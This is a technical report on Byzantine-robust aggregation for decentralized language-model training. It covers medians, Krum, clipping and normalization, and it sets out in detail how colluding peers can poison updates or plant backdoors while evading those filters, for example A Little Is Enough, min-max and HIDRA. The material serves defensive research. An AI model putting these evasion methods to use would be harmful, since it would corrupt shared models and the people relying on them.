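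Their simplest case has an odd number of peers who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many peers there are. Another case uses a distribution with a long upper tail, whose density is 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median about 1.26, so the median is 16% too low, and adding peers does not correct it. They use such cases to prove that, for any number of peers and even with none malicious, these three rules fail on some simple convex problems with bounded-variance noise that ordinary averaging solves.

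They also demonstrated the failure on handwritten digits, with half the training data from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class are similar, so the middle of the updates nearly always comes from the two largest classes. Models trained with these rules learned only those two of the ten classes. Trimming has a milder form of the same bias because it discards values from the same tails.

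Karimireddy and colleagues warn about language tasks, where gradient noise tends to be heavy-tailed, and about small batches, which produce clusters. They consider the rules probably adequate for image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. Pseudo-gradients resemble the large-batch case. If the noise in each inner step is independent and its tails are not too heavy, the gap between mean and median stays about the same size as H grows, while the common signal grows in proportion to H. AdamW also helps by limiting the change in any parameter to roughly the learning rate per step, so one unusual batch cannot dominate the sum. The bias from skewed noise is therefore probably much smaller in DiLoCo than in step-by-step training, but the noise in real pseudo-gradients still needs to be measured.

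Long rounds do not help with lasting differences between peers. If one honest peer in ten trains on Finnish text, the parameters that matter for Finnish may receive one large update and nine small ones, and the median will then be small. González and colleagues describe the same problem in federated learning, where robust rules treat honest updates as outliers when data differ. The bias matters mostly in runs where peers choose their own text.

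### Pseudo-gradients from 8 to 20 peers

Statisticians usually apply medians to far larger samples than a DiLoCo round provides. The original experiments used eight peers, and Sarfi and colleagues report that the live 72-billion-parameter SparseLoCo run capped participation at 20. The conditions in the table must hold for the peers present in each round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses. If an operator sets b = 3 for 20 peers and participation falls to eight, Krum has one peer too few for its guarantee, and the trimmed mean has only two values left to average.

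*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested an even smaller group of four participants, who exchanged accumulated local updates. Trimming the highest and lowest values left two per parameter. When two of the four sent their own honest update multiplied by −10, half of the robust rules failed. Two malicious peers make up half of a group this small, and no rule can guarantee anything when half the peers are malicious.

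Even when the conditions hold, the share of malicious peers matters more than the number of peers. Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution, and two of eight peers send hugely negative values. The median is then the mean of the second- and third-lowest honest values, which on average lies 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean. A trimmed mean with b = 2 shifts by 0.48 standard deviations. With five malicious peers out of 20, also a quarter, the median still shifts by about 0.43. Extra peers reduce random noise in the result, but they reduce this bias only if they also lower the malicious share.

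A shift of 0.42 standard deviations matters because honest peers' pseudo-gradients are nearly perpendicular. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, the top of the range reported for *Streaming DiLoCo*, the honest standard deviation is about three times the common signal, so the median shifts by about 1.3 times the signal. Attackers who know the direction of the honest update and always push against it could cancel it, or slightly reverse it if the signal is spread evenly over the parameters. This estimate is rough because it treats the spread as random noise around a fixed signal.

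Krum works worse with nearly perpendicular updates. Suppose seven honest updates have length 1 and a pairwise similarity of 0.1. The squared distance between any two of them is 1.8, but the squared distance from each to an update of all zeros is only 1. With eight peers and b = 1, Krum scores each update by summing its five smallest squared distances, so the zeros score 5 and every honest update scores 8.2. Krum picks the lowest score, which belongs to the zeros, and the round contributes nothing. One peer could stall training this way without computing anything, whenever honest similarity is below one half. If NNM is applied first, the zeros enter every mixture as one update out of seven and shrink the step by about a seventh.

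AdamW affects the shape of the spread in pseudo-gradients as well as its size. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the covariance of DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Adam divides each entry by an estimate of its typical size, but even a perfect estimate would not remove the correlations between entries.

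A rule that sorts each parameter separately ignores these correlations. If the honest updates are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), a malicious (4, 1) stays within the honest range in each entry, even though the two entries of an honest update are always equal. The median becomes (3, 2), which also breaks that pattern. Distance rules consider all entries together, but correlated noise concentrates the honest spread in relatively few directions. Those directions dominate the distances, so a deviation in a direction where honest updates vary little barely changes a peer's score.

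A different inner optimizer might reduce this problem. Belilovsky and colleagues tested SOAP and SPlus, which rotate each weight matrix's update into coordinates where its entries are less correlated, then normalize it. With 64 peers, a 178-million-parameter model and H = 30, the loss was higher than with data-parallel training by 4.8% for SOAP, 3.1% for SPlus and 11% for AdamW. If the noise is more evenly spread, an attacker should also have less room in any single direction. However, the experiments had no attackers, and correlations between successive inner steps can restore some of the unevenness.

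### The price of discarding honest work

*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) notes that when nobody attacks, averaging is provably optimal and needs fewer steps. Belilovsky and colleagues similarly note that in DiLoCo, equal weights give the least noise of any weighted average if the peers' updates are equally noisy in every direction. Each rule above protects against attacks but uses less of the honest peers' information.

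For normally distributed noise, the median of eight peers is about as noisy as the average of six, and the median of 20 is about as noisy as the average of 14. Krum keeps only one update, however many peers there are. In Belilovsky and colleagues' runs of 3.55 billion tokens, picking one of eight updates each round would leave about 440 million tokens' worth of training in the final model. *AGGREGATHOR*, a paper on a Byzantine-tolerant training system, criticizes schemes in which workers agree on a single estimate for wasting most of the computation, and the same objection applies to Krum. Krum's output is also the wrong scale for DiLoCo. When the similarity between peers' pseudo-gradients is 0.1, one pseudo-gradient is about 2.2 times as long as the average of eight, so an outer learning rate tuned for averaging would make the steps too large.

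The nearest measurement in DiLoCo itself comes from research on model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (July 2026) replaced DiLoCo's average with several merging rules in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* They used eight peers, H = 30, a 178-million-parameter model and no outer momentum, and tuned the learning rates for each rule.

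Two of the rules discard part of each update. TIES removes the entries with the smallest magnitudes from every update, chooses a sign for each parameter by a vote weighted by magnitude, and averages only the values with that sign. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

| Method | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 2.881 |
| DiLoCo with plain averaging | 2.990 |
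| DARE | 2.993 |
| TIES | 2.997 |

DARE and TIES came this close only at the lowest sparsity tried, where they removed a tenth of the entries, and both got steadily worse as they removed more. Horoi and colleagues conclude that the rules did well at low sparsity mainly because their output was then close to the plain average. That explanation is convincing for DARE but less so for TIES, which still discards every value with the losing sign, and that would be roughly three values in eight among nearly perpendicular updates. TIES also worked best with an outer learning rate of 0.7, against 1.6 for plain averaging, which suggests that its update was quite different. The TIES result is therefore mild evidence that a rule can discard many honest values for each parameter with little loss in performance, provided the outer learning rate is retuned. One merging rule, Iso-C, beat the average, but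 it reshapes the combined update rather than excluding peers.

Neither TIES nor DARE protects against a malicious peer. If two honest peers send 0.9 and 1.1 and a malicious peer sends −17, TIES elects the negative sign, discards the honest values and returns −17, whereas the plain average is −5. DARE's random dropping leaves the average as exposed as before. The experiment measures what honest peers lose when a rule departs from the average, not how robust the rule is.

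### Direct evidence from language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a median, trimmed mean, Krum or NNM under attack in DiLoCo-style pre-training of a language model. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of that setting.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in scale. It pre-trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with its layers divided among groups of eight workers, three of them malicious in each group. Replacing the averaging of gradients within groups with Krum or with Bulyan, a related filter, did not significantly change convergence. But the attackers corrupted the signals passed between layers, which separate trusted verifiers were checking, and did not falsify the gradients they submitted for averaging. Krum also requires at least nine workers to tolerate three attackers, and each group had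 only eight. The test is therefore better evidence of how these rules affect convergence than of how well they resist attacks. It suggests that discarding most gradients may hurt less than the noise calculation implies, at least over 5,000 steps with an exchange at every step.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) tested robust rules against malicious workers by training a character-level GPT on the works of Shakespeare. Three of the 20 workers were malicious, and each worker had a different part of the text. Perplexity fell from over 60 to between 10 and 12 with every method tested. The model had only 0.4 million parameters, and the workers sent gradients with momentum rather than updates accumulated over many AdamW steps.

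Some fine-tuning experiments combine local steps with larger language models. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 to classify news articles and questions while malicious participants sent updates close to the current shared model. Their filter, a neural network that compares participants' updates in groups, improved accuracy by 1.21% and lowered perplexity by 13.34% relative to existing defenses. Participants trained only small matrices added to a frozen model, so the updates and the possible damage differ from those in pre-training.

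The best evidence for accumulated updates under attack is still the 2024 image experiments by Allouah and colleagues, which used NNM with a trimmed mean. Those experiments had short rounds and small networks. The Covenant-72B run had untrusted peers and real pseudo-gradients, but Lidin and colleagues relied on Gauntlet, a mechanism that rewards useful contributions, to encourage honest participation. The run's success is therefore not evidence of how a median or a distance filter would have performed.

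## Clipping and normalizing updates

The Covenant-72B run limited the norm of each submitted update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This takes very little computation and stops the crudest attack, a single enormous update. But an attacker can still choose the update's direction, which matters because honest pseudo-gradients differ so much that they mostly cancel in the average.

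### Three ways to limit size

Clipping to a fixed norm shortens long updates and leaves short ones alone. With a threshold C, each update x becomes

x × min(1, C/‖x‖).

Clipping an update by its norm does not change its direction. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from clipping by value, which caps each entry separately and can therefore change the update's direction.

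Rescaling gives every update the same length, which can be 1 or the median norm of the round's updates. Unlike clipping, it also lengthens short updates, so a peer that sends a tiny vector of random noise gets as much weight as one that trained properly.

Centered clipping measures distance from a reference point v, which serves as a guess at the honest mean. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed it alongside their criticism of medians and Krum. One pass computes

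v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where τ is the clipping radius. By default, v starts as the previous round's combined update and the rule makes a single pass. Any further pass uses the last result as its reference. With v = 0, one pass is the same as clipping every update to norm τ and averaging.

The three peers from the start of this report, who sent 0.9, 1.1 and −17, show the differences. The honest mean is 1.

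| Rule | What −17 becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −17 | −5 |
| Clip to norm 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Rescale to norm 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Rescale to the median norm, 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.37 |
| Centered clipping with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, one pass | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Centered clipping does best here because its reference point happens to be exactly right. If v starts at 0, the first pass gives only 0.17, and later passes rise towards 0.75. If v starts at 1, later passes fall towards the same value. More passes therefore remove the effect of a bad starting point, but not the attacker's influence. If all honest updates lie within τ of the reference, b malicious peers can keep the final result up to τb/(n − b) away from the honest mean.

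Karimireddy and colleagues prove a more general bound for up to 10% malicious peers. If δ is the malicious share and ρ² the mean squared distance between two honest updates, the squared error after l passes is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ × (the starting squared error) + 4,000δρ².

At δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that each pass shrinks the starting error's term by 3%, and the remaining term is 400ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize these constants. The theorem shows that the error stays in proportion to the honest spread, but its bound is too loose to use for choosing a radius.

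### The right radius changes during a run

In the simple model of a round, the typical length of an honest update is

η√(H²(‖m‖² + ζ²) + Hσ²).

With the values used earlier (σ² = 100, ζ² = 1 and a signal of length 1), this length is about 10η at H = 1, 69η at H = 30 and 742η at H = 500. A threshold tuned for 30-step rounds would cut a typical 500-step update to less than a tenth of its length. Using the 500-step threshold for 30-step rounds would let an attacker send an update nearly 11 times as long as a typical honest one.

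With AdamW, the exact numbers differ, but the pseudo-gradient's length still depends on H. AdamW's step length depends mostly on the learning rate η, not on the size of the gradient, so the pseudo-gradient's length should be roughly proportional to η. It should also grow with H, at a rate between √H and H, depending on how closely the directions of successive steps agree. Going from H = 30 to H = 500 could multiply the length by anything from 4 to 17, so an operator has to measure it.

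The learning-rate schedule causes a similar problem within a single run. Lidin and colleagues report that the inner learning rate in Covenant-72B rose to 0.00012 over the first 50 rounds and then fell to a tenth of that. If update norms fell in proportion, a threshold set at the peak would later admit a malicious update ten times as long as an honest one. In an average over 20 peers, that update would contribute half the length of an honest update, while the 19 honest peers together would contribute about 0.36 of that length if their pairwise cosine similarity were 0.1. A threshold set for the end of the run would instead shorten honest updates tenfold at the peak.

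A schedule of thresholds fixed in advance would not have worked either. The Covenant team held the inner learning rate flat for 13,500 steps because fewer peers took part than planned, and raised it again for a final phase on better data. Late in the run, the team also cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which reduced each update's effect on the model but did not change the right threshold for the updates.

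This problem arose earlier in private federated learning, where privacy guarantees require a limit on each participant's influence. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) notes that a fixed threshold can clip too much or too little as training proceeds, and uses the median norm of one round's updates as the threshold for the next. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), each participant sends one bit indicating whether its update was within the threshold, and the server adjusts the threshold until a chosen fraction of updates fall below it. With n participants, one that sends a false bit changes the measured fraction by only 1/n.

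The median norm is also a sensible choice against attackers, because it always lies between the smallest and largest honest norms if fewer than half the peers are malicious. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes* uses the median of all norms since training began, which lags when norms shrink. If norms followed a cosine decay from 1 to 0.1, that median would be about 0.55 at the end, or 5.5 times the current honest norm. A median from the current or previous round avoids this lag.

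A fixed threshold is sometimes enough. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), on models for Google's phone keyboard, the estimated median norm stabilized, so the threshold could be fixed at 5. Results were not very sensitive to the exact value, especially when the server's learning rate was tuned with it. But *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) found that a median-based threshold fell quickly over training as gradients shrank. Neither result transfers directly to DiLoCo, where AdamW's step size depends little on the gradient's size and the inner learning rate usually decays.

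Clipping can also precede a median or a trimmed mean. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping at a fixed threshold before aggregation improved robustness against some attacks but was useless or harmful against others. The paper's adaptive version consistently improved robustness in image classification while preserving the theoretical guarantees of the aggregation rule that followed. The gain was largest when peers' data differed most and the attacks were strongest. The experiments did not involve language models or DiLoCo.

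### Four colluders against sixteen honest peers

Suppose 20 peers send updates of length 1. Sixteen are honest, and any two of their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The squared length of their sum is

16 + 16 × 15 × 0.1 = 40,

so they contribute a vector of length √40/20, or about 0.32, to the average. The other four peers collude and all send the same vector. Nothing cancels, and they contribute 4/20 = 0.20. A fifth of the peers thus have nearly two thirds as much influence as the other four fifths, although every update has exactly the same length.

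Removing noise from the honest peers' contribution makes the comparison worse for them. Belilovsky and colleagues split each pseudo-gradient into a mean and independent noise, and averaging divides the noise variance by the number of peers. If honest peers share the same mean, a cosine of c implies that this common signal has length √c. At c = 0.1, the signal in the honest contribution has length 0.8 × 0.316, or about 0.25, and the rest is noise that varies from round to round. Colluders who could estimate the signal's direction and push against it with 0.20 would cancel about four fifths of it.

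In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, the cosine similarity between peers peaked at about 0.1 early in training, stayed near 0 for most of the run, and ended near −0.1. The next table repeats the calculation for several values.

| Cosine between honest peers | Contribution of 16 honest peers | Part that is common signal | Contribution of 4 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
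| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.05 | 0.10 | – | 0.20 |

When the pairwise cosine between honest updates is zero, the value measured for most of training, four colluders have as much influence as sixteen honest peers, and at negative values they have more. The table stops at −0.05 because sixteen vectors cannot all have a pairwise cosine below −1/15. The main experiments in *Streaming DiLoCo* could measure −0.1 because they used only two peers, so that value cannot apply to a network of 20.

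A cosine of exactly zero would also mean that honest peers had no common signal, which is unlikely if the run keeps improving. The true value is probably slightly positive, or positive in only some parts of the model. *Streaming DiLoCo* found much higher similarity in the first transformer layer than in the others, so the same number of colluders would have less relative influence there.

Adding peers does not solve the problem if the malicious share stays the same. Colluders can match the common signal once their ratio to honest peers exceeds √c, which means they make up more than √c/(1 + √c) of all peers. This threshold is 24% at c = 0.1 and 9% at c = 0.01.

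Longer rounds may help. Douillard and colleagues compared H = 250, 500 and 1,000 with eight peers and found that the similarity among updates increased with H, as the simple model predicts. With randomly divided data, similarity also rose towards the end of training as the learning rate fell, the opposite of the trend in *Streaming DiLoCo*. When each peer had a different kind of text, updates were less alike, and the norm of their average fell as one over the square root of the number of peers, just as it would for perpendicular updates of equal length.

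These measurements come from different setups, so it is unclear which would apply to a new run. Horoi and colleagues add that more inner steps make the averaged pseudo-gradient less like the update that tightly synchronized training would produce. This is compatible with Douillard and colleagues' result, since peers' updates can become more similar to one another while their average moves further from the synchronized update. An operator can measure pairwise similarity from the submitted updates, but colluders who send nearly identical vectors will raise the average similarity.

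Like the κ criterion, a norm limit applies to all parameters together, so it allows large errors in a few of them. In a 150-million-parameter model, an update of length 1 has entries of about 0.00008 if it is spread evenly over all parameters. A malicious peer could put the entire length into one entry, making it about 12,000 times as large. Limiting the norm of each layer separately would stop an attacker from putting the entire length into one layer, but the attacker could still concentrate each layer's share in a few entries.

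### Centered clipping and its known reference point

Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping by training ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were malicious in three of the attacks and eleven in a fourth. At each step, every worker sent a message computed from batches of 32 images. Centered clipping gave the best accuracy in almost all experiments. It also worked well on the unbalanced digit data on which the median and Krum learned only two classes.

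However, much of the protection came from momentum. Without it, an attack that hid small changes within the spread of honest workers' gradients significantly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centered clipping. With momentum, where workers sent running averages of their gradients, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues also tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and reported good accuracy with all of them, which is surprising for a 10,000-fold range. Later work found the method more sensitive to the radius.

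*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) identified a weakness in centered clipping's reference point. Earlier attacks added a harmful change to the current honest mean. Centered clipping often shortened these attacks because it measures distance from the previous combined update. But attackers can usually work out that update too. If they add the harmful change to it instead, the change can be as large as the clipping radius without being clipped. The rule limits only distance, so they can choose any direction and repeat it over many rounds. Each successful round also moves the next reference point in their favor.

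With five attackers among 25 clients, this reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of centered clipping with strong momentum, the configuration that had looked safest, by nearly 35%. The reduction was 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, but only 5% to 7% on simpler images of clothing. Özfatura and colleagues also found that centered clipping was more likely to diverge with a radius of 10 or more. With a radius of 0.1, strong momentum and different data at each client, the model did not train properly even without attackers.

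In DiLoCo every peer can compute the reference point, because each holds the shared model before and after every round and can work out the combined update from the difference. The reference point may also be of little use to the defender. Suppose all honest updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to those of the previous round. The previous average of 20 updates then has length 0.22, and a new honest update lies 1.02 from it, compared with 1 from zero. Clipping around the previous average instead of zero therefore gains nothing, since τ still has to be about as large as a whole honest update to leave honest updates intact. An attacker then gets about the same allowance as under ordinary norm clipping.

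Measurements by Özfatura and colleagues point to a similar problem. The average cosine between honest messages and the reference point was between −0.03 and 0.3, depending on momentum and radius. For malicious messages it was between 0.27 and 0.94, and higher than the honest value in every configuration. Rejecting the updates that point furthest from the reference would therefore have removed honest clients' updates first.

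Sequential centered clipping is a proposed defense that makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their messages align with the reference and splits the sorted list into groups. It then forms small buckets with one randomly chosen client from each group. It averages and clips one bucket at a time, and each result becomes the reference for the next bucket. With 25 clients and buckets of three, there are nine successive reference points, and malicious clients do not know which one will be used to clip their messages.

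This brought accuracy close to that of attack-free training when clients used moderate momentum. Özfatura and colleagues recommend momentum because, without it, malicious clients can land in several groups and end up in the same bucket. In an open network, the random choice would also have to come after the upload deadline. Every peer in Covenant-72B computes the combined update itself and so must know the bucket order, and an attacker who learned the order early could predict the reference points again.

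### Why the live runs chose simple normalization

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. The run lasted 20,000 rounds and averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers with equal weight. Peers used DeMo, so each update was a short list of frequency components, and the run divided each list by its own norm before averaging. It then took the sign of every entry in the average, which controls the length of the final step. Without the earlier normalization, one enormous update could still decide all the signs.

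The run also scored peers by how useful their updates were, but Lidin and colleagues worried that a peer could send one extremely large update before its score fell and the system reduced its weight. Normalization limits the effect of such an update from the first round. They rejected more sophisticated defenses because many add a lot of computation or slow convergence.

Normalization takes very little computation by comparison, because it needs only one norm per update and no comparisons between peers. In Covenant-72B, where peers send 64 of every 4,096 entries, computing the norm means adding up about 1.1 billion squares for each peer. Normalization also keeps every honest update in the average.

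Lidin and colleagues expected normalization to do little harm to honest training because peers draw their data from the same distribution, so the norms of valid updates should be similar. They report that it had no effect on convergence in simulations where every peer cooperated, and that it significantly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers in practice. The first finding is more useful because it directly tests whether normalization harms honest training. The second is reported without accuracy figures or a description of the attacks, so it is weak evidence that normalization works against determined colluders.

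Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median norm instead of to length 1. The difference matters for methods with inner steps, where lowering the inner learning rate makes the updates smaller. Covenant's inner rate fell tenfold, while its outer rate stayed at 1 for most of the run. Scaling every update to length 1 would have cancelled that decay, but the median norm falls along with the honest updates. Templar-1B did not have this problem because its learning rate alone set the step size after the sign operation.

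Both versions give every selected peer about the same weight, so an operator with four selected accounts has four times the influence of an operator with one. In the 15-peer average of Templar-1B, three colluders would contribute a combined update of norm 0.20 before the sign operation, compared with 0.23 from twelve honest peers with perpendicular updates. Normalization prevents one account from dominating a round, but the live runs depend on their scoring systems to keep groups of malicious accounts out of the average.

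## Attacks that hide inside the honest spread

Clipping and filtering rely on malicious updates looking unusual. Colluders can evade both by sending updates that an honest peer might have sent, with the same small bias in every round.

### A Little Is Enough

Until 2019, research on Byzantine peers mostly assumed that an attacker had to make large changes. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many parameters can be sufficient. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every colluder sends

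μ + zσ.

The attacker wants this value to be the median. Among n peers, that takes a majority of ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 values at or beyond it (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). The b colluders supply b of these, so s = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − b honest peers must happen to lie further out on the same side. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the largest suitable z satisfies

Φ(z) = (n − b − s) / (n − b) = (n − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1) / (n − b),

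where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses, use this form. The first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper divided by n instead of by the number of honest peers, which gives larger shifts.

With 20 peers and four attackers, seven of the 16 honest peers must lie further out, so Φ(z) = 9/16 and z is about 0.16. With eight attackers, only three of the 12 honest peers must, so Φ(z) = 9/12 and z is about 0.67. Doubling the number of attackers makes the shift about four times as large.

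Four peers out of 20 can move a plain median about twice as far, by about 0.31 standard deviations, if they send enormous values instead. But the smaller shift also gets past rules that measure distance. In a model with many parameters, every honest update is far from the honest mean, because its small deviations add up over all the entries. If that distance is scaled to 1, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2, while a colluder at z = 0.16 has a squared distance of only about 1.02 from each honest update and 0 from its accomplices. With n = 20 and b = 4, Krum adds up each update's 14 smallest squared distances and picks the update with the lowest total. The total is about 11 for a colluder and about 24 for an honest peer, so Krum picks a colluder, and it would still do so at z = 1.

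Baruch and colleagues tested this with 51 workers on small image networks. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the workers colluding at z = 1, accuracy fell from 59.6% by the following proportions:

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while the robust rules concentrated it by discarding honest updates and keeping malicious ones. More generally, *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposed kinds of attack, "sneak" and "siege", against which no single rule is guaranteed to improve on the average.

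These accuracy losses overstate what a carefully hidden shift would do. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the formula above gives z = 0.36, well below the 1 and 1.5 that Baruch and colleagues used to disrupt training. Their backdoor tests stayed within the limit, at z = 0.2. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, here a bright five-by-five-pixel patch in the corner of an image. With 12 attackers, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked on 81% of triggered images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 55.6% with the trimmed mean and 52.5% with Krum, a drop that someone training a new model might not notice. The version of *A Little Is Enough* published later that year extended the tests to CIFAR-100 and reported that fewer than 25% of workers could cut accuracy by 50%.

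### Attacks on direction and distance

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses this attack and another from 2019 in the same form, as the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. In *A Little Is Enough*, the vector is the standard deviation of each parameter with its sign reversed, which need not point against the honest update. In the other attack, inner-product manipulation, the vector is the honest mean with its sign reversed, so the colluders send −ε times the honest mean for some positive ε.

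Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, introduced the inner-product manipulation attack to show that keeping an aggregation rule's output close to the honest mean is not enough for training to make progress. The output must also have a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. If the honest mean is short, a vector can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction.

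Their example for Krum has six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22. Three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's value is at distance zero from the other two and close to two honest values, so its score is 0.024, while the best honest score is 0.030. Krum picks the lowest score, so it returns −0.1 and the parameter moves the wrong way. The plain average of all nine values is 0.11, which has the right sign.

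An attacker can provably reverse the median's update when honest peers outnumber malicious ones by exactly one and the honest mean of every parameter is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest peers. With 13 honest peers out of 25, that threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. Training eventually meets this condition, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum and the noise does not. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the median failed with 12 malicious workers and Krum failed with 11. The median was most vulnerable to large values of ε and Krum to small ones. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* points out that the plain average keeps its direction unless ε exceeds n/b − 1, which is 4 when four of 20 peers are attackers.

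*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) replaced the fixed multiple with a search. The attacker starts from the honest mean, chooses a harmful direction and moves as far in it as a distance limit allows. In the min-max attack, the malicious update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In the min-sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. Neither attack requires knowledge of the combining rule.

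These limits are loose when pseudo-gradients are nearly perpendicular. Take 16 honest updates of length 1 with pairwise cosine similarity 0.1. The squared distance between any two is 1.8, but the squared distance from each to their mean, which has length 0.40, is 0.84. The min-max limit then allows a shift of √(1.8 − 0.84), or 0.98, in the direction opposite to the mean. The shifted update points backwards with length 0.58, so it also satisfies any norm limit that the honest updates satisfy. If four colluders send it, the length of the average of all 20 updates falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and training moves half as far. Min-sum allows a slightly smaller shift of 0.92.

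Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small network (AlexNet) and 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. Each client sent one gradient per round. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The number before the slash is for attackers who saw the honest gradients, and the number after it is for attackers who did not.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum |
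|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 / 18.1 | 17.4 / 13.7 | 30.1 / 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 / 19.7 | 27.8 / 31.7 | 30.8 / 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 / 30.0 | 35.5 / 40.6 | 44.5 / 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 / 19.4 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 33.5 / 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 / 19.7 | 34.7 / 34.1 | 39.6 / 39.5 |

The attacks did more damage when clients' data differed more, because the honest gradients then varied more and malicious ones could deviate further without standing out. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the trimmed mean lost at most 12 points to any of these three attacks.

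More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses. The subtle attacks *A Little Is Enough*, inner-product manipulation and min-sum were among the most effective on handwritten digits, but random noise and reversed signs did more damage on CIFAR-10. An operator therefore needs to prepare for both subtle and crude attacks.

### HIDRA and the limits of stronger filters

The error guarantees of medians, trimmed means and similar rules get worse as the number of parameters grows. Statisticians have designed filters without this weakness. They find the direction in which the updates vary most and compare the variance there with a threshold based on clean data. If the variance is too high, they reduce the weight of updates that lie far out in that direction, then repeat the check. If a share δ of the updates is malicious, the error is at most of order √δ times the largest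 standard deviation of the honest updates in any one direction, regardless of the number of parameters.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) attacks the practical versions of these filters. Finding the most variable direction exactly takes time proportional to d³ with standard methods, or about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. Implementations therefore cut each update into chunks of perhaps 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately. The attack, called HIDRA, shifts the malicious values in each chunk as far as the threshold allows. The squared errors of the chunks add up, so the total error is again of order √(δd). A 150-million-parameter model has 150,000 chunks of this size, so the total error would be about 390 times the error in one chunk.

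Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and image networks of 0.3 to 1.7 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits, by 70 points on images of clothing and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setup. With 600 images per client, five passes over the data and batches of 10, each client took about 300 local steps per round. That is close to DiLoCo's 500, so a filter can fail even when rounds are long. Choudhary and colleagues say that HIDRA is not meant to be stealthy and that a specialized defense could detect it.

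DiLoCo with 20 peers could avoid the chunks. The differences between 20 updates span at most 19 directions, and a filter can find the direction in which they vary most from a 20 × 20 table of inner products, whatever the size of the model. Choudhary and colleagues mention approximate methods whose compute grows with n²d, which is manageable when n is small.

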